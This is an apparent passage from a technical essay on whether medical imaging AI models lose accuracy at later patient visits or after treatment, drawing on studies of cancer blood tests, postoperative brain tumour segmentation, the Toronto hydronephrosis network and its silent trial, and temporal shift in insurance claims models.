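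*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test's sensitivity depends on how many of the sick people are only just sick. Suppose that a person has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L, and that the laboratory measures glucose with some error. Someone whose true level is 7.1 can easily get a reading below 7.0, but someone at 12 almost never will. In two of the paper's simulations, 20% of people had the disease. Sensitivity was 85% when many people had values near the cut-off, and 98% when the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups.

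### A blood test with a published sensitivity for each stage

The same pattern appears in a blood test, now sold as Galleri, that uses machine learning to look for signs of many types of cancer in fragments of DNA. *Clinical validation of a targeted methylation-based multi-cancer early detection test* (2021) reports results for 2,823 people with cancer and 1,254 without.

| Cancer stage | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
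|---|---|---|
| I | 16.8% | 14.5–19.5% |
| II | 40.4% | 36.8–44.1% |
| III | 77.0% | 73.4–80.3% |
| IV | 90.1% | 87.5–92.2% |

Specificity was 99.5%. The overall sensitivity of 51.5% is an average across the cancer stages of these patients, and it would be lower in a group with more early cancers.

In this test, advanced disease is easier to find. If the same holds for a patient under follow-up, untreated disease that worsens should become easier to detect at later visits, and disease that shrinks should become harder to detect. The boy in the invented hydronephrosis record would probably be easier to flag at seventeen months, when his swelling was grade 4, than at eleven months, when it had eased to grade 2.

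The figures do not show that the test was trained on the wrong stages, since a small tumour may release so little DNA that no training data would help. Weak detection at early stages still matters for patients because screening is meant to find cancer before it spreads. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (2026) describes a randomised trial of yearly testing in 142,942 British adults. Stage IV diagnoses fell by 14%, but the trial missed its main goal, a significant reduction in stage III and IV cancers combined. Low sensitivity at stages I and II may be part of the reason, though the trial was not designed to test this.

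### What surgery does to a brain scan

Treatment can change the signs of a disease much faster than the disease itself does. Researchers have studied this most closely in gliomas, a common family of brain tumours, of which glioblastoma is the most aggressive. Before an MRI scan, patients receive gadolinium, an injected contrast agent that brightens certain tissue on T1-weighted images. An untreated glioblastoma typically appears as a large mass with a bright rim.

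Surgeons remove as much of a glioblastoma as they safely can. Helland, Ferles and colleagues (2023), in *Segmentation of glioblastomas in early post-operative multi-modal MRI with deep neural networks*, collected scans of 956 patients from 12 hospitals. The average tumour measured 35 ml before surgery and 3 ml afterwards. In 352 patients, less than 0.175 ml remained, which the researchers counted as complete removal.

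After glioblastoma surgery, the remaining tumour is often a few small fragments around a cavity, which may contain fluid, air or blood. *Assessing Impact of Data Quality in Early Post-Operative Glioblastoma Segmentation* (Helland, Bouget and colleagues, 2026) reports that bleeding, tissue handled during surgery, small strokes and the materials surgeons use to stop bleeding can all look bright like tumour on these scans. Hospitals try to scan within 72 hours of the operation because healing tissue also brightens later. Scars and radiation damage then cause further changes.

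Bright tissue thus becomes a less reliable sign of tumour after surgery, which means that P(y | x, t) has changed. Experts distinguish fresh blood from tumour by comparing images taken before and after the contrast agent is given. Fresh blood is already bright on the first image, while tumour is bright only on the second. A network given only the second image cannot make this comparison.

### Measuring overlap

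Researchers usually judge segmentation by the Dice score, which compares the region A that the network marks with the region B that an expert marks:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score is 1 if the regions match exactly and 0 if they do not overlap at all. The same volume of error lowers the score more when the target is small. If a network misses 1 ml of a 35 ml tumour and wrongly marks 1 ml of other tissue, the overlap is 34 ml and the score is 68/70, or 0.97. With the same errors on a 3 ml remnant, the overlap is 2 ml and the score is 4/6, or 0.67. A lower Dice score after surgery therefore need not mean that the network has become worse at recognising tumour.

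### Harder images or the wrong training

Scores may also fall after surgery because a network learned only from untreated patients, or because postoperative scans are harder for any network, including one trained on them. Only the first cause would support the claim that models trained on early examinations fail on later ones. In several studies that seem to show such a failure, the postoperative scores come from models already trained on postoperative scans.

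*DeepEOR* (Zanier, Da Mutten and colleagues, 2022) reports an average Dice score of 0.59 on scans taken before glioma surgery and 0.29 on scans taken after. For the part of the tumour that brightens with contrast, the scores were 0.62 and 0.21. The preoperative and postoperative scores come from different sets of models. The researchers trained the first set on preoperative scans of 1,053 patients, then retrained it on 72 postoperative scans to produce the second, which they tested on other postoperative scans. They don't report how the original models did on postoperative scans. The lower postoperative scores could reflect the difficulty of the images, the shortage of training data or both.

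*Automated volumetric assessment of pituitary adenoma* (Da Mutten, Zanier and colleagues, 2023) used a similar design for tumours of the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain. Each of 193 patients had one scan before surgery and one three months after, and the researchers again trained separate models. On 20 further patients, the average Dice score was 0.62 for scans taken before surgery and 0.046 for those taken after. Starting the postoperative model from the preoperative one did not help.

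The small size of the tumours left after surgery explains much of the model's difficulty here. The median tumour volume in the test patients fell from 6.37 ml to 0.06 ml, which is about 60 voxels at the resolution the researchers used. Their software deleted any marked volume smaller than 50 pixels, so it could have discarded a nearly correct outline of a typical remnant. Most of the postoperative training scans contained no tumour, so the model had few examples of remnants to learn from.

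More training data improves results only up to a point. In Helland and colleagues' 2023 study of 956 patients, networks trained on scans from the first days after surgery reached a Dice score of 0.61. This is about three times the score for bright tumour in *DeepEOR*, though the patients and methods differed, and human experts agreed with one another about as well. Similar networks score around 0.9 on untreated glioblastomas. Most of the gap probably comes from the small, ambiguous tumour remnants left after surgery, which experts also struggle to outline.

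### A direct test on treated patients

To find out whether a network fails on postoperative scans because of its training, researchers have to test two networks on those scans, one trained with postoperative scans and one trained without them. Baig, Vidic and colleagues (2024) did this in *Segmentation of pre- and posttreatment diffuse glioma tissue subregions including resection cavities*, using 647 scans from public collections. The treated patients were scanned a median of 237 days after surgery, and most had also received radiation and chemotherapy.

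The researchers trained the same standard network four times: on 310 pretreatment scans, on 226 posttreatment scans, on all 536 scans, and on a random mixture of 226 scans. They tested each version on scans of other patients, including 25 posttreatment scans. The networks had to mark bright tissue, the dead core that some tumours have, and the abnormal tissue around them. The tumour core consists of the bright tissue and the dead core, while the whole lesion includes all three regions but not the surgical cavity. The table gives average Dice scores.

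| Region | Pretreatment network, untreated patients | Pretreatment network, treated patients | Joint network, treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Tumour core | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Bright tissue | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Dead core | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The network trained on untreated patients did much worse after treatment, and a network trained on both treated and untreated patients did significantly better in every region. The table shows roughly how much of the loss came from the training data. For the whole lesion, joint training recovered 0.18 of the 0.20 drop in score, so almost all of the loss came from the training data. For the tumour core, it recovered 0.18 of 0.35. For bright tissue, it recovered only 0.07 of 0.20, so most of that loss was due to harder images or smaller targets.

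The pretreatment network's performance on treated patients varied widely between scans. Its median score for the whole lesion was 0.81, but a quarter of the scans scored 0.55 or less and another quarter scored 0.90 or more. For bright tissue, its median was 0.80, close to the joint network's 0.81, so the difference in their average scores came mainly from a minority of scans that the pretreatment network got badly wrong.

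The joint network had learned from more scans than the pretreatment network, but this was not the main cause of its advantage. A network trained on a smaller mixture of 226 scans still did significantly better on treated patients than the pretreatment network, which was trained on 310, in every region except the dead core.

The pretreatment and posttreatment scans differed in more than treatment, which weakens the design. Of the 396 pretreatment scans, 355 came from BraTS, a yearly competition in brain tumour segmentation, and already had expert labels. The posttreatment scans came from other collections, and different experts labelled them. Those differences could explain some of the loss. They probably mattered little for the whole lesion, because the network trained only on treated patients, and so without BraTS scans, had an average score of 0.90 on untreated patients, the same as the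 pretreatment network's. The test included only 25 treated patients, so the exact sizes of the losses remain uncertain.

### Training on both stages together

The network trained only on treated patients marked a surgical cavity in 59% of the untreated patients, none of whom had been operated on. Most of its training scans contained a cavity, so it had apparently learned to mark one even when there was none. Its score for the dead core in untreated patients was 0.38, roughly half the pretreatment network's, probably because it labeled dead tissue as a cavity, which can look similar.

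Joint training fixed most of this. The network trained on all 536 scans marked false cavities in 7% of untreated patients, and the one trained on the smaller mixture did so in 14%. The full joint network also matched each specialised network on the type of patient that network was trained for. It was slightly better than the pretreatment network at marking the tissue around the tumour, and neither specialised network was significantly better than it.

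So in this task a developer did not have to choose between early and late scans. But the network trained on the smaller mixture was worse than the pretreatment network at finding the dead core in untreated patients. It had trained on fewer untreated patients, so replacing early scans with late ones can worsen performance on these patients when the total number of scans is fixed.

### Results from 2026

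In 2024, the BraTS organisers replaced their competition on untreated gliomas with one on treated patients. Scores on untreated tumours had almost stopped rising by then, with the winning score increasing only from 0.882 in 2022 to 0.885 in 2023. Larger postoperative datasets have since raised scores on treated patients too, but these are still lower than scores on untreated tumours.

Bouget, Faanes and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic and standardized reporting of perioperative MRIs*, trained separate networks on thousands of scans. The average Dice score was 0.87 for the tumour core before surgery, 0.70 for bright remnants after it and 0.77 for the surgical cavity. With only the contrast image, the network for remnants had a specificity of 51%, so it wrongly found tumour in about half of the patients who had none left. Adding the image from before the contrast injection, and the difference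 between the two, raised specificity to 64%. Two more types of image raised it to 71%, while sensitivity stayed near 95%. Some of the confusion between blood and tumour therefore came from missing information that more patients with the same types of image would not have supplied.

The average of 0.70 conceals large differences between groups of postoperative patients.

| Source of scans | Number of scans | Dice score | Sensitivity | Specificity |
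|---|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS | 1,316 | 0.80 | 98% | 78% |
| Trondheim, Norway | 407 | 0.62 | 95% | 60% |
| Gothenburg, Sweden | 199 | 0.47 | 77% | 85% |

Bouget and colleagues link the fall in Dice scores to the size of the remnants, which averaged 15 ml in the BraTS scans and 3.7 ml in Gothenburg. Many of the BraTS patients were scanned months after surgery, when the tumour had often grown back. The network missed about one patient in fifty in BraTS and nearly one in four in Gothenburg. This is another example of the spectrum effect, here among treated patients. The network's higher specificity in Gothenburg suggests that it also marked tumour less readily there.

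Image quality is also an explanation, along with size. In the 2026 study of data quality, Helland and colleagues had neurosurgeons grade scans from the same two hospitals. Most of the Gothenburg scans were low quality, mainly because the slices were thick, at about 5 mm. Networks trained only on high-quality images did much worse on low-quality ones. A comparison of Gothenburg with BraTS therefore can't separate the effect of disease stage from the effect of how the hospital makes its images.

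The study also shows that a network can fail after treatment mostly through false alarms rather than missed tumours. Its networks were trained on scans taken from 423 patients within 72 hours of surgery, and the best reached a Dice score of 0.61. They detected tumour in 90–96% of the patients who had some left, but their specificity was only 13–26%, so at least 74% of the patients whose tumour had been completely removed would have received a false alarm.

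Some of those alarms may have been right. Two neurosurgeons separately judged the quality of the expert outlines for 187 patients and disagreed on 54. In some cases where a neurosurgeon thought the outline was too small, the network had marked a larger remnant. The reference answers are less certain after surgery than before, which lowers the measured accuracy of even a very good network.

### Is a treated patient a new task?

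A sceptic could say that none of this is distribution shift, because the task itself changes after treatment. A surgeon wants to know where the tumour is in an untreated brain, and whether any of it is left after the operation. No sensible developer would expect one network to answer both questions without being trained to.

The study by Baig and colleagues gives this objection some support. The pretreatment network had no label for a surgical cavity, so it could not have marked one correctly. It seems to have labelled many cavities as dead core, because its average score on treated patients was 0.20 for dead core alone but 0.45 when the researchers counted dead core and cavity as one region. For treated patients, the researchers also counted scarring and radiation damage as part of the abnormal tissue around the tumour, and did not count a thin bright line along the edge of the cavity as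 tumour. The network had not been given these new definitions, so the drop in its scores for the whole lesion and tumour core overstates how far the signs of the disease itself had changed.

Bright tissue is a fairer test because its definition changed least. Training only on untreated patients lowered performance there by 0.07, which is statistically significant but much smaller than the main reported losses. However, one network handled both treated and untreated patients with a single set of labels and almost no loss in performance, which suggests that the two tasks have a fair amount in common. Treating them as one task makes sense if the software will receive scans that aren't marked as treated or untreated, as may well happen in a hospital.

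In hydronephrosis, the objection is stronger for scans taken after pyeloplasty than for those taken before it. The Toronto network predicts whether surgeons will ever operate on a child's kidney. After pyeloplasty they already have, and a doctor would want to know something else, such as whether the urine now drains. Failure on these scans would be weak evidence of how well the network makes the prediction it was built for.

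But for a child who has not had surgery, the question is the same at every visit, even as the swelling comes and goes. For these children, the evidence from brain surgery matters less than the spectrum effect. The boy in the invented record eventually needed an operation, but his scan at eleven months showed only grade 2 swelling. A network might well miss him at that visit, and training on more scans from eleven-month-olds would not necessarily help, because the scan may not have shown how bad the obstruction would become.

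## The case that a single examination is enough at any visit

If most children who need surgery have badly swollen kidneys from the start, and the swelling lasts until the operation, then a scan from any visit is enough. This is the best argument for a single-visit model. It requires that the same rule for reading an image hold at every visit, so that P(y | x, t) hardly changes with t, and that an early image contain about as much information as a later one. Growth or treatment could change the rule, and a slowly developing disease could make early images uninformative even if the rule stays the same.

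### What the first scan already shows

Simple measurements from a first ultrasound predict surgery well. In *Ultrasound-Based Scoring System for Indication of Pyeloplasty in Patients With UPJO-Like Hydronephrosis*, Li, McGrath and colleagues (2020) studied 353 infants at a Canadian hospital, 81 of whom had a pyeloplasty. The infants' median age at the first visit was three months. Each infant received 0 to 4 points for each of three signs: the grade of swelling, the width of the renal pelvis, and how much longer the swollen kidney was than the other. For example, an infant with grade 3 swelling (3 points), a renal pelvis 17 mm wide (3 points) and a swollen kidney 12% longer than the other (2 points) would score 8.

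This score had an AUROC of 0.902 without a neural network or a second visit. A threshold of 8 points gave 78% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a threshold of 7 gave 85% and 81%.

Surgeons also often operate on kidneys that look much the same as they did on the first scan. Children's Hospital Colorado describes a three-hospital study of infants with grade 3 or 4 kidney swelling. Among those who had at least two ultrasounds before a pyeloplasty, doctors reported worsening in only 40%, and the rest were stable. But the study enrolled only infants whose first scan already showed severe swelling, and the median time from first visit to surgery was 2.6 months, which left little time for change.

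Infants whose swelling starts out mild are a harder test of a single examination. Li and colleagues describe two who had very mild swelling at first and worsened over repeated visits until surgeons operated. They call these the only surgical patients who scored below 8, but a sensitivity of 78% implies that about 18 of the 81 surgical patients did. Worsening on repeat ultrasounds was also one of the hospital's official reasons to operate, so the outcome depended partly on events after the first scan. An AUROC of 0.90 is impressive under those conditions, but the infants the score misses are the ones follow-up is meant to catch.

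A kidney's appearance on the first ultrasound may predict the surgeon's decision better than it predicts how the kidney drains. AUANews' *Association between the hydronephrosis outcome prediction score and obstruction* (2023) describes a score adapted from that of Li and colleagues. Among 180 children who had a renogram, which tests drainage, the score from the first ultrasound predicted obstruction with an AUROC of only 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.55–0.77). This estimate is uncertain because only 19 of the children had an obstruction. Half of the children scored 8 or more, so the group probably contained few of the mild cases that are easiest to rule out.

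### How the Toronto network reads two images

The Toronto group's network uses images instead of measurements. Erdman, Rickard and colleagues (2019) describe an early version in *Automated machine learning-driven renal ultrasound interpretation accurately predicts future surgical intervention*. It is a Siamese network, with two identical branches, one for each view of the kidney.

In each branch, seven convolutional layers detect small patterns in the image and combine them into larger ones, and a linear layer condenses the result into a list of numbers. The network joins the two lists into one list of 1,024 numbers. Two more linear layers turn this into a probability of surgery.

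The researchers tested the 2019 version on their 89 most recent patients. It reached an AUROC of 0.922 with both views, 0.913 with the lengthwise view alone and 0.899 with the crosswise view alone. Erdman, Skreta and colleagues reported 0.93 the following year in *Predicting Obstructive Hydronephrosis Based on Ultrasound Alone*, with 286 kidney ultrasounds from 89 patients. The 0.922 and 0.93 figures each combine scans from different visits, so they don't show whether the network did better at some visits than at others.

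### First scans against latest scans

Hua and colleagues made that comparison in 2022. They retrained the network on 321 Toronto patient records, covering 600 visits, and tested it on each test patient's first ultrasound and then on the latest. The test patients were 80 from the original Toronto data, 202 from the Toronto silent trial and 102 from Stanford. Khondker and colleagues published the work in a medical journal in August 2025, with the same patient groups and main conclusion.

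The table gives the 2022 results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the share of flagged patients who need surgery, across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of positives, which was 12% in the silent trial.

| Patients | Scan | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto test set | First | 0.895 (0.799–0.946) | 0.659 (0.436–0.806) |
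| Toronto test set | Latest | 0.927 (0.844–0.967) | 0.741 (0.498–0.874) |
| Toronto silent trial | First | 0.930 (0.873–0.961) | 0.565 (0.361–0.721) |
| Toronto silent trial | Latest | 0.956 (0.916–0.979) | 0.711 (0.457–0.849) |
| Stanford | First | 0.867 (0.549–0.994) | 0.699 (0.315–0.922) |
| Stanford | Latest | 0.863 (0.574–0.979) | 0.676 (0.295–0.909) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but in both Toronto groups the network did better on the latest scans by both measures. In the Toronto test set, it put 10.5% of pairs in the wrong order with first scans and 7.3% with latest scans, a reduction of almost a third. In the silent trial, its AUPRC was 0.15 higher with latest scans than with first scans.

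This is the opposite of what one would expect if the network did worse on later examinations. The results are therefore evidence against a large loss of performance at later visits in Toronto, though they don't rule out a smaller one. A child's latest scan before surgery is likely to show more advanced disease, which is easier to recognise, and this could hide some loss of performance on older children's kidneys.

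The network had also trained on scans from all visits, each as a separate example. Comparing its results on early and late scans therefore can't show how a network trained only on early scans would handle late ones, which is the case that worries people who expect patient-time shift to cause missed diagnoses.

"First" and "latest" are also weak stand-ins for age and disease stage. The Toronto children could be any age under two when they entered the study, and neither paper reports results by age or says how much time passed between the two scans.

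Some children had only one scan, so there was no interval between examinations. The 80 patients in the Toronto test set made 153 visits, fewer than two each on average. If those who returned made three visits each, more than half of the 80 came only once. A patient with one scan contributes the same image to both rows of the table, which makes the two results more similar.

### One network or two

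The journal article describes the experiment differently. Hua and colleagues compared one network's predictions on first and latest scans, whereas Khondker and colleagues write that they "trained and compared two baseline models using the first or latest ultrasound". Testing one network on both scans shows whether the visit matters when doctors use the model, while the effect of which visits are used for training can be seen by training two networks. The two-network design would also come closer to a test of training on early scans.

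The 2022 description is probably the right one. The caption of the journal's supplementary table repeats the earlier wording almost exactly and refers to a single model's performance "given ultrasounds from" the first or the latest visit. The article also repeats that scans from different visits served as independent training examples, which fits one network trained on all of them. The public code, stan-hua's *temporal_hydronephrosis*, lists one file for the single-visit network, but the same file could train one model or two.

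Other details don't match either. Both papers describe a random 70:30 split of the Toronto data, but 321 training patients and 80 test patients make an 80:20 split. A 70:30 split would have left about 120 patients for testing and given narrower intervals. Hua and colleagues also write that patients in the training data most often had three visits. That would require an average of at least two, but 600 visits among 321 patients average 1.9. The papers may count kidneys in one place and patients in another. These inconsistencies make it harder to know exactly which scans the researchers compared, though they don't overturn the results.

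### Four ways to combine visits

If a single scan is enough, adding a child's earlier scans should not improve the prediction. Hua and colleagues tested this with methods borrowed from research on recognising actions in video, treating a child's visits as the frames of a very short video.

- **Averaging** runs the single-visit network on every scan and averages the raw scores before converting them to a probability.
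- **Convolutional pooling** combines the visits earlier, when each scan has become a list of 1,024 numbers. It keeps the largest value at each position in the lists, so a sign that was strong at any visit stays strong in the combined list.
- **The temporal shift module** works between the convolutional layers. It moves some of the patterns detected at each visit one visit forward and others one visit back, so the next layer processes each scan together with parts of its neighbours. The final prediction comes from the latest visit.
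- **Long short-term memory (LSTM)** goes through the visits in sequence and carries a memory from one to the next. Adjustable gates control what it adds, keeps and discards. The version used here goes through the sequence in both directions.

Averaging and pooling ignore the order of the scans. Suppose that one child's kidney gets worse and its raw scores over three visits are −2, 0 and 2, while another's improves and scores 2, 0 and −2. Both averages are 0, which converts to a 50% chance of surgery. Pooling also gives the same result if the order of the scans is reversed. Only the temporal shift module and the LSTM could learn that a worsening kidney is more worrying than an improving one. But neither receives dates, so they can't distinguish a change over three months from the same change over two years.

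The table shows the AUROC of each method after retraining, next to the single-visit network's result on the latest scan.

| Method | Toronto test set | Toronto silent trial | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest scan only | 0.927 (0.844–0.967) | 0.956 (0.916–0.979) | 0.863 (0.574–0.979) |
| Averaging | 0.852 (0.750–0.917) | 0.932 (0.861–0.967) | 0.808 (0.538–0.978) |
| Convolutional pooling | 0.949 (0.896–0.977) | 0.968 (0.940–0.985) | 0.850 (0.483–0.994) |
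| Temporal shift | 0.841 (0.712–0.918) | 0.962 (0.925–0.981) | 0.850 (0.512–0.992) |
| LSTM | 0.939 (0.875–0.972) | 0.966 (0.937–0.983) | 0.915 (0.706–0.995) |

No method was significantly better than using the latest scan alone. Pooling gave the best results in Toronto, with gains of one to two points. Pooling ignores the order of the scans, and the LSTM, which uses it, did no better there, so any real gain probably came from having several scans of the same kidney, with little added by the trend between them. But patients averaged fewer than two visits, so the networks had few trends to learn from.

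The poor results for averaging are misleading. When the researchers averaged the scores of the original single-visit network without retraining it, the AUROC in the Toronto test set was 0.922, almost the same as for the latest scan alone. The retrained version also did badly in Philadelphia, scoring 0.781 compared with 0.903 for the single-visit network. Every Philadelphia patient had only one scan, so the drop must have come from the retraining and doesn't show whether earlier scans contain useful information.

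### What the intervals leave open

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that there is no difference, or that the study was too small to detect one. The width of the intervals shows which explanations remain possible. At Stanford, the interval for first scans runs from 0.549, little better than guessing, to 0.994, almost perfect. Only about ten of the 204 Stanford examples (5%) were positive. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the Stanford sample was too small to show whether the methods differed.

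The Toronto intervals are narrower but still leave a wide range. The interval for a difference depends on the standard errors of the two results, SE₁ and SE₂, and on the correlation r between them:

SE_difference² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

In the Toronto test set, the published intervals imply standard errors of roughly 0.037 for first scans and 0.031 for latest scans. If the two results were uncorrelated, the 95% interval for the 0.03 difference in AUROC would run from about −0.06 to 0.13. The same patients supplied both sets of scans, so the results are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.10. These figures are rough, but they show that the data are compatible both with no difference and with an AUROC 0.10 higher on latest scans, a gap most doctors would consider important.

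The researchers could have narrowed this range by calculating the interval for the difference directly from the paired scans. Instead, they checked whether each multi-visit method's result fell outside the single-visit network's own interval. Under that rule, retrained temporal shift was significantly worse in the Toronto test set, because its result of 0.841 was just below the interval's lower limit of 0.844. In the other paper, however, Khondker and colleagues describe the shortfalls of temporal shift and averaging as not significant.

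To show that first and latest scans are equally good, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say three points of AUROC, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. Neither paper did so. Their data support the narrower conclusion that, in Toronto, nobody has yet shown a benefit from waiting for a later scan or adding earlier ones. Khondker and colleagues write that the findings should not extend beyond their institution.

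### Which children a threshold would miss

Neither paper reports sensitivity at a fixed threshold, so a uniform drop in scores at one visit would not show in their results.

The 2019 version of the network comes closest to providing a result by visit. When Erdman and colleagues allowed it to miss 5% of surgical cases, it correctly identified 53% of the cases that never needed surgery. Of those correctly identified cases, it could identify 58% from the first ultrasound and 87% by the second. Out of every 100 children who never needed surgery, the first scan would therefore have cleared about 31 and two scans about 46, so a second scan was clearly useful for this purpose.

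Repeated scans could also add risk. If doctors stopped following a child after any low score, each new scan would be another chance to clear a sick child by mistake. If each scan had a 5% chance of missing a surgical case and the errors were independent, two scans would miss 9.75% of surgical cases. Errors on the same kidney are probably not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the researchers give only the overall rate.

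Later tests of the network's score, which the group named the Hydronephrosis Severity Index, used a fixed threshold but did not separate the results by visit. In *The hydronephrosis severity index*, Erdman, Rickard and colleagues (2022) chose a threshold for 90% sensitivity on Toronto data and applied it unchanged at three other hospitals. The lowest sensitivity was 85%, and specificity was above 50% at every hospital. In the full article two years later, Erdman and colleagues reported sensitivities of at least 80% at the outside hospitals and more than 90% among 202 further Toronto patients.

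Specificity was lowest at a hospital where every patient had high-grade swelling. It could also fall at later visits within one hospital, since children whose swelling disappears stop coming and severe cases make up more of the remaining group. The threshold would then produce more false alarms, even if growth did not change how an obstructed kidney looks.

Children would still need follow-up even if one scan gave a very accurate forecast, because the network predicts whether surgeons will ever operate, not whether they should operate now. According to *Personalized Medicine in Pediatric Urology*, changes in swelling and kidney function over time may be more informative for that decision than the degree of swelling at a single examination. Khondker and colleagues warn doctors against using the network's results alone to discharge a child early or to recommend surgery.

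## The case that equipment, file handling and calendar time explain the failures

A model can fail on later examinations for reasons unrelated to the patients' bodies. The Toronto group found the cause of one such failure, in its 2020 silent trial, by changing one thing at a time.

### How the silent trial worked

Kwong and colleagues describe the silent trial as a stage between developing a model on old records and running a clinical trial in which the model influences care. From August to December 2020, clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children examined and treated infants with hydronephrosis as usual. A separate research team ran the network on the ultrasounds from each visit, recorded its scores and later looked up which children had surgery.

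Hiding the scores from clinicians protects patients from an untested model. It also keeps the scores from influencing the outcomes used to test the model, since a surgeon might operate because of a high score and make the prediction come true.

A silent trial can also expose faults that the usual test on old data would miss. When researchers hold back a random fifth of a dataset for testing, those scans come from the same years, machines and files as the training scans. In a silent trial, the network runs on whatever scans the hospital produces that day. Researchers can also check practical matters during the trial. In Toronto, a prediction took less than a minute on average, and 68% of the 44 patients and families who answered a questionnaire supported the use of AI in their care.

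### From 0.90 to 0.50

The first trial collected 523 kidney observations from 150 children. The network's AUROC fell from 0.90 on the random fifth of the original data to 0.50 in the trial, where it flagged every kidney, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

The reported confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that the network gave practically every kidney the same score. Every pair of kidneys would then be a tie, and a tie counts as half. Random scores would have given a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.56 in a sample of this size. Growth is an unlikely cause of such a failure, because many of the trial's infants were the same ages as those in the training data, and the network failed on them too.

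Kwong and colleagues tested three possible causes of the failure. The children in the trial were younger, at an average of 35 weeks compared with 61 in the training data. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% compared with 36%). The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and normalisation. The table shows the results of testing each possible cause.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
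|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same trial, age and kidney side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same trial, age then blanked out | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Same trial, side then blanked out | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Same trial, images re-saved as JPEG files | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Same trial, re-saved images plus age and side | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |

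The researchers first gave a new version of the network each child's age and the kidney's side as extra inputs. If the network had failed because it lacked the children's ages, this should have helped, but the AUROC barely changed. They then set every child's age to zero and, in a separate test, every kidney's side to zero. Each change improved performance slightly, so the extra inputs had been slightly reducing it.

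These tests could not by themselves rule out age as a cause, because even a perfect correction for age would have failed if the network was getting almost nothing useful from the images.

The training scans were processed JPEG files, while the trial's scans were PNG files, some processed and some not. JPEG, unlike PNG, saves space by discarding fine detail. Processing the trial's scans in the same way as the training scans did not help, but when the researchers also saved the processed scans as JPEG files and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.84.

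Kwong and colleagues do not identify which property of the files mattered. JPEG compression leaves faint block patterns that a network might learn to depend on. A difference in how the software scaled brightness when it loaded each format would more easily explain the identical scores.

Re-saving the files is convincing evidence because, without changing the children, their ages or the scanners, it recovered 0.34 of the 0.40 that the network had lost. Much else differed between the training data and the trial. Philips machines made 60% of the training scans but only 23% of the trial's, and Samsung's share rose from 2% to 15%. The share of observations from kidneys that went to surgery rose from 11% to 26%. No statistical comparison of the two datasets could have separated the effects of all these differences.

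### What the repair left unexplained

Age was therefore not the main cause of this collapse, but it could still have had a smaller effect. Even after the repair, the AUROC was five or six points below the original 0.90. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance may explain some of the gap, as may the change in scanners or in the mix of patients.

Specificity at the chosen threshold recovered much less than the AUROC did. Using images alone, the repaired network cleared about 101 of the 387 observations of kidneys that never needed surgery. At the original specificity of 69%, it would have cleared 267. The threshold came from older data and was evidently too low for the new scores. The network still raised many false alarms, but it missed only one or two of the 136 surgical cases.

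The last two rows of the table are a fairer test of whether the network needed a child's age as an input, because the images were usable by then. Adding age and side together raised AUROC by one point and specificity from 26% to 32%. The gains are small, the intervals overlap, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of age from that of side. In a second silent trial, the network did just as well without either input.

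The ages also shifted in the wrong direction to settle the dispute, because the network was tested on younger children than it was trained on. Lin and colleagues found in newborn brains that an age mismatch can reduce performance by very different amounts depending on its direction, so a good result on younger infants is little reassurance about older children.

For the second trial, Kwong and colleagues retrained the network on the original data and the first trial's data, then tested it on 711 new observations from 202 patients. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.92, sensitivity was 97–99% and specificity was 52–54%. This result can't be attributed to the file repair alone, because the training data had also changed. The new patients also had milder disease, which is easier to rule out. The renal pelvis measured less than 6 mm in 40% of observations, compared with 30% in the first trial.

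The researchers broke these results down by sex, side of the swelling, scanner and postal area. The AUROC was 0.89 on Philips machines, 0.92 on Samsung and 0.93 on Toshiba, with a sensitivity of at least 96% on each. So the make of scanner mattered little once the network had trained on a broader mix of machines. They did not break the results down by age or visit number, although age had been one of the first suspected causes.

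### How often a change of year makes a model worse

The Toronto fault was specific to one hospital's files. Studies of insurance and hospital records give a better idea of how often calendar time harms prediction models, because they cover many years and outcomes.

The broadest of these studies, *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023), covers more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and 242 outcomes, including new diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and medical procedures. For each outcome and year, the researchers trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on the current year. They counted an outcome as shifted that year if the newer model was significantly better and its AUROC was more than 0.01 higher.

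The simpler method of checking whether an old model's AUROC falls from one year to the next can't distinguish an outdated model from a year in which outcomes were harder to predict. A model trained in 2017 to predict slow blood clotting did worse in 2018, but so did a model trained in 2018, so retraining would not have helped. The method can also miss an outdated model. In 2020, when the pandemic disrupted routine care, the previous year's model for predicting colonoscopies had a higher AUROC than it had in 2019, but a model trained in 2020 did much better still. The simpler method missed 61 of the 98 tasks that Ji and colleagues identified as shifted, and flagged 35 others that they did not.

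The same problem affects the Toronto result. Nobody trained a network on the first trial's patients alone, so the last five or six points of AUROC could be due to those patients being harder for any network to classify.

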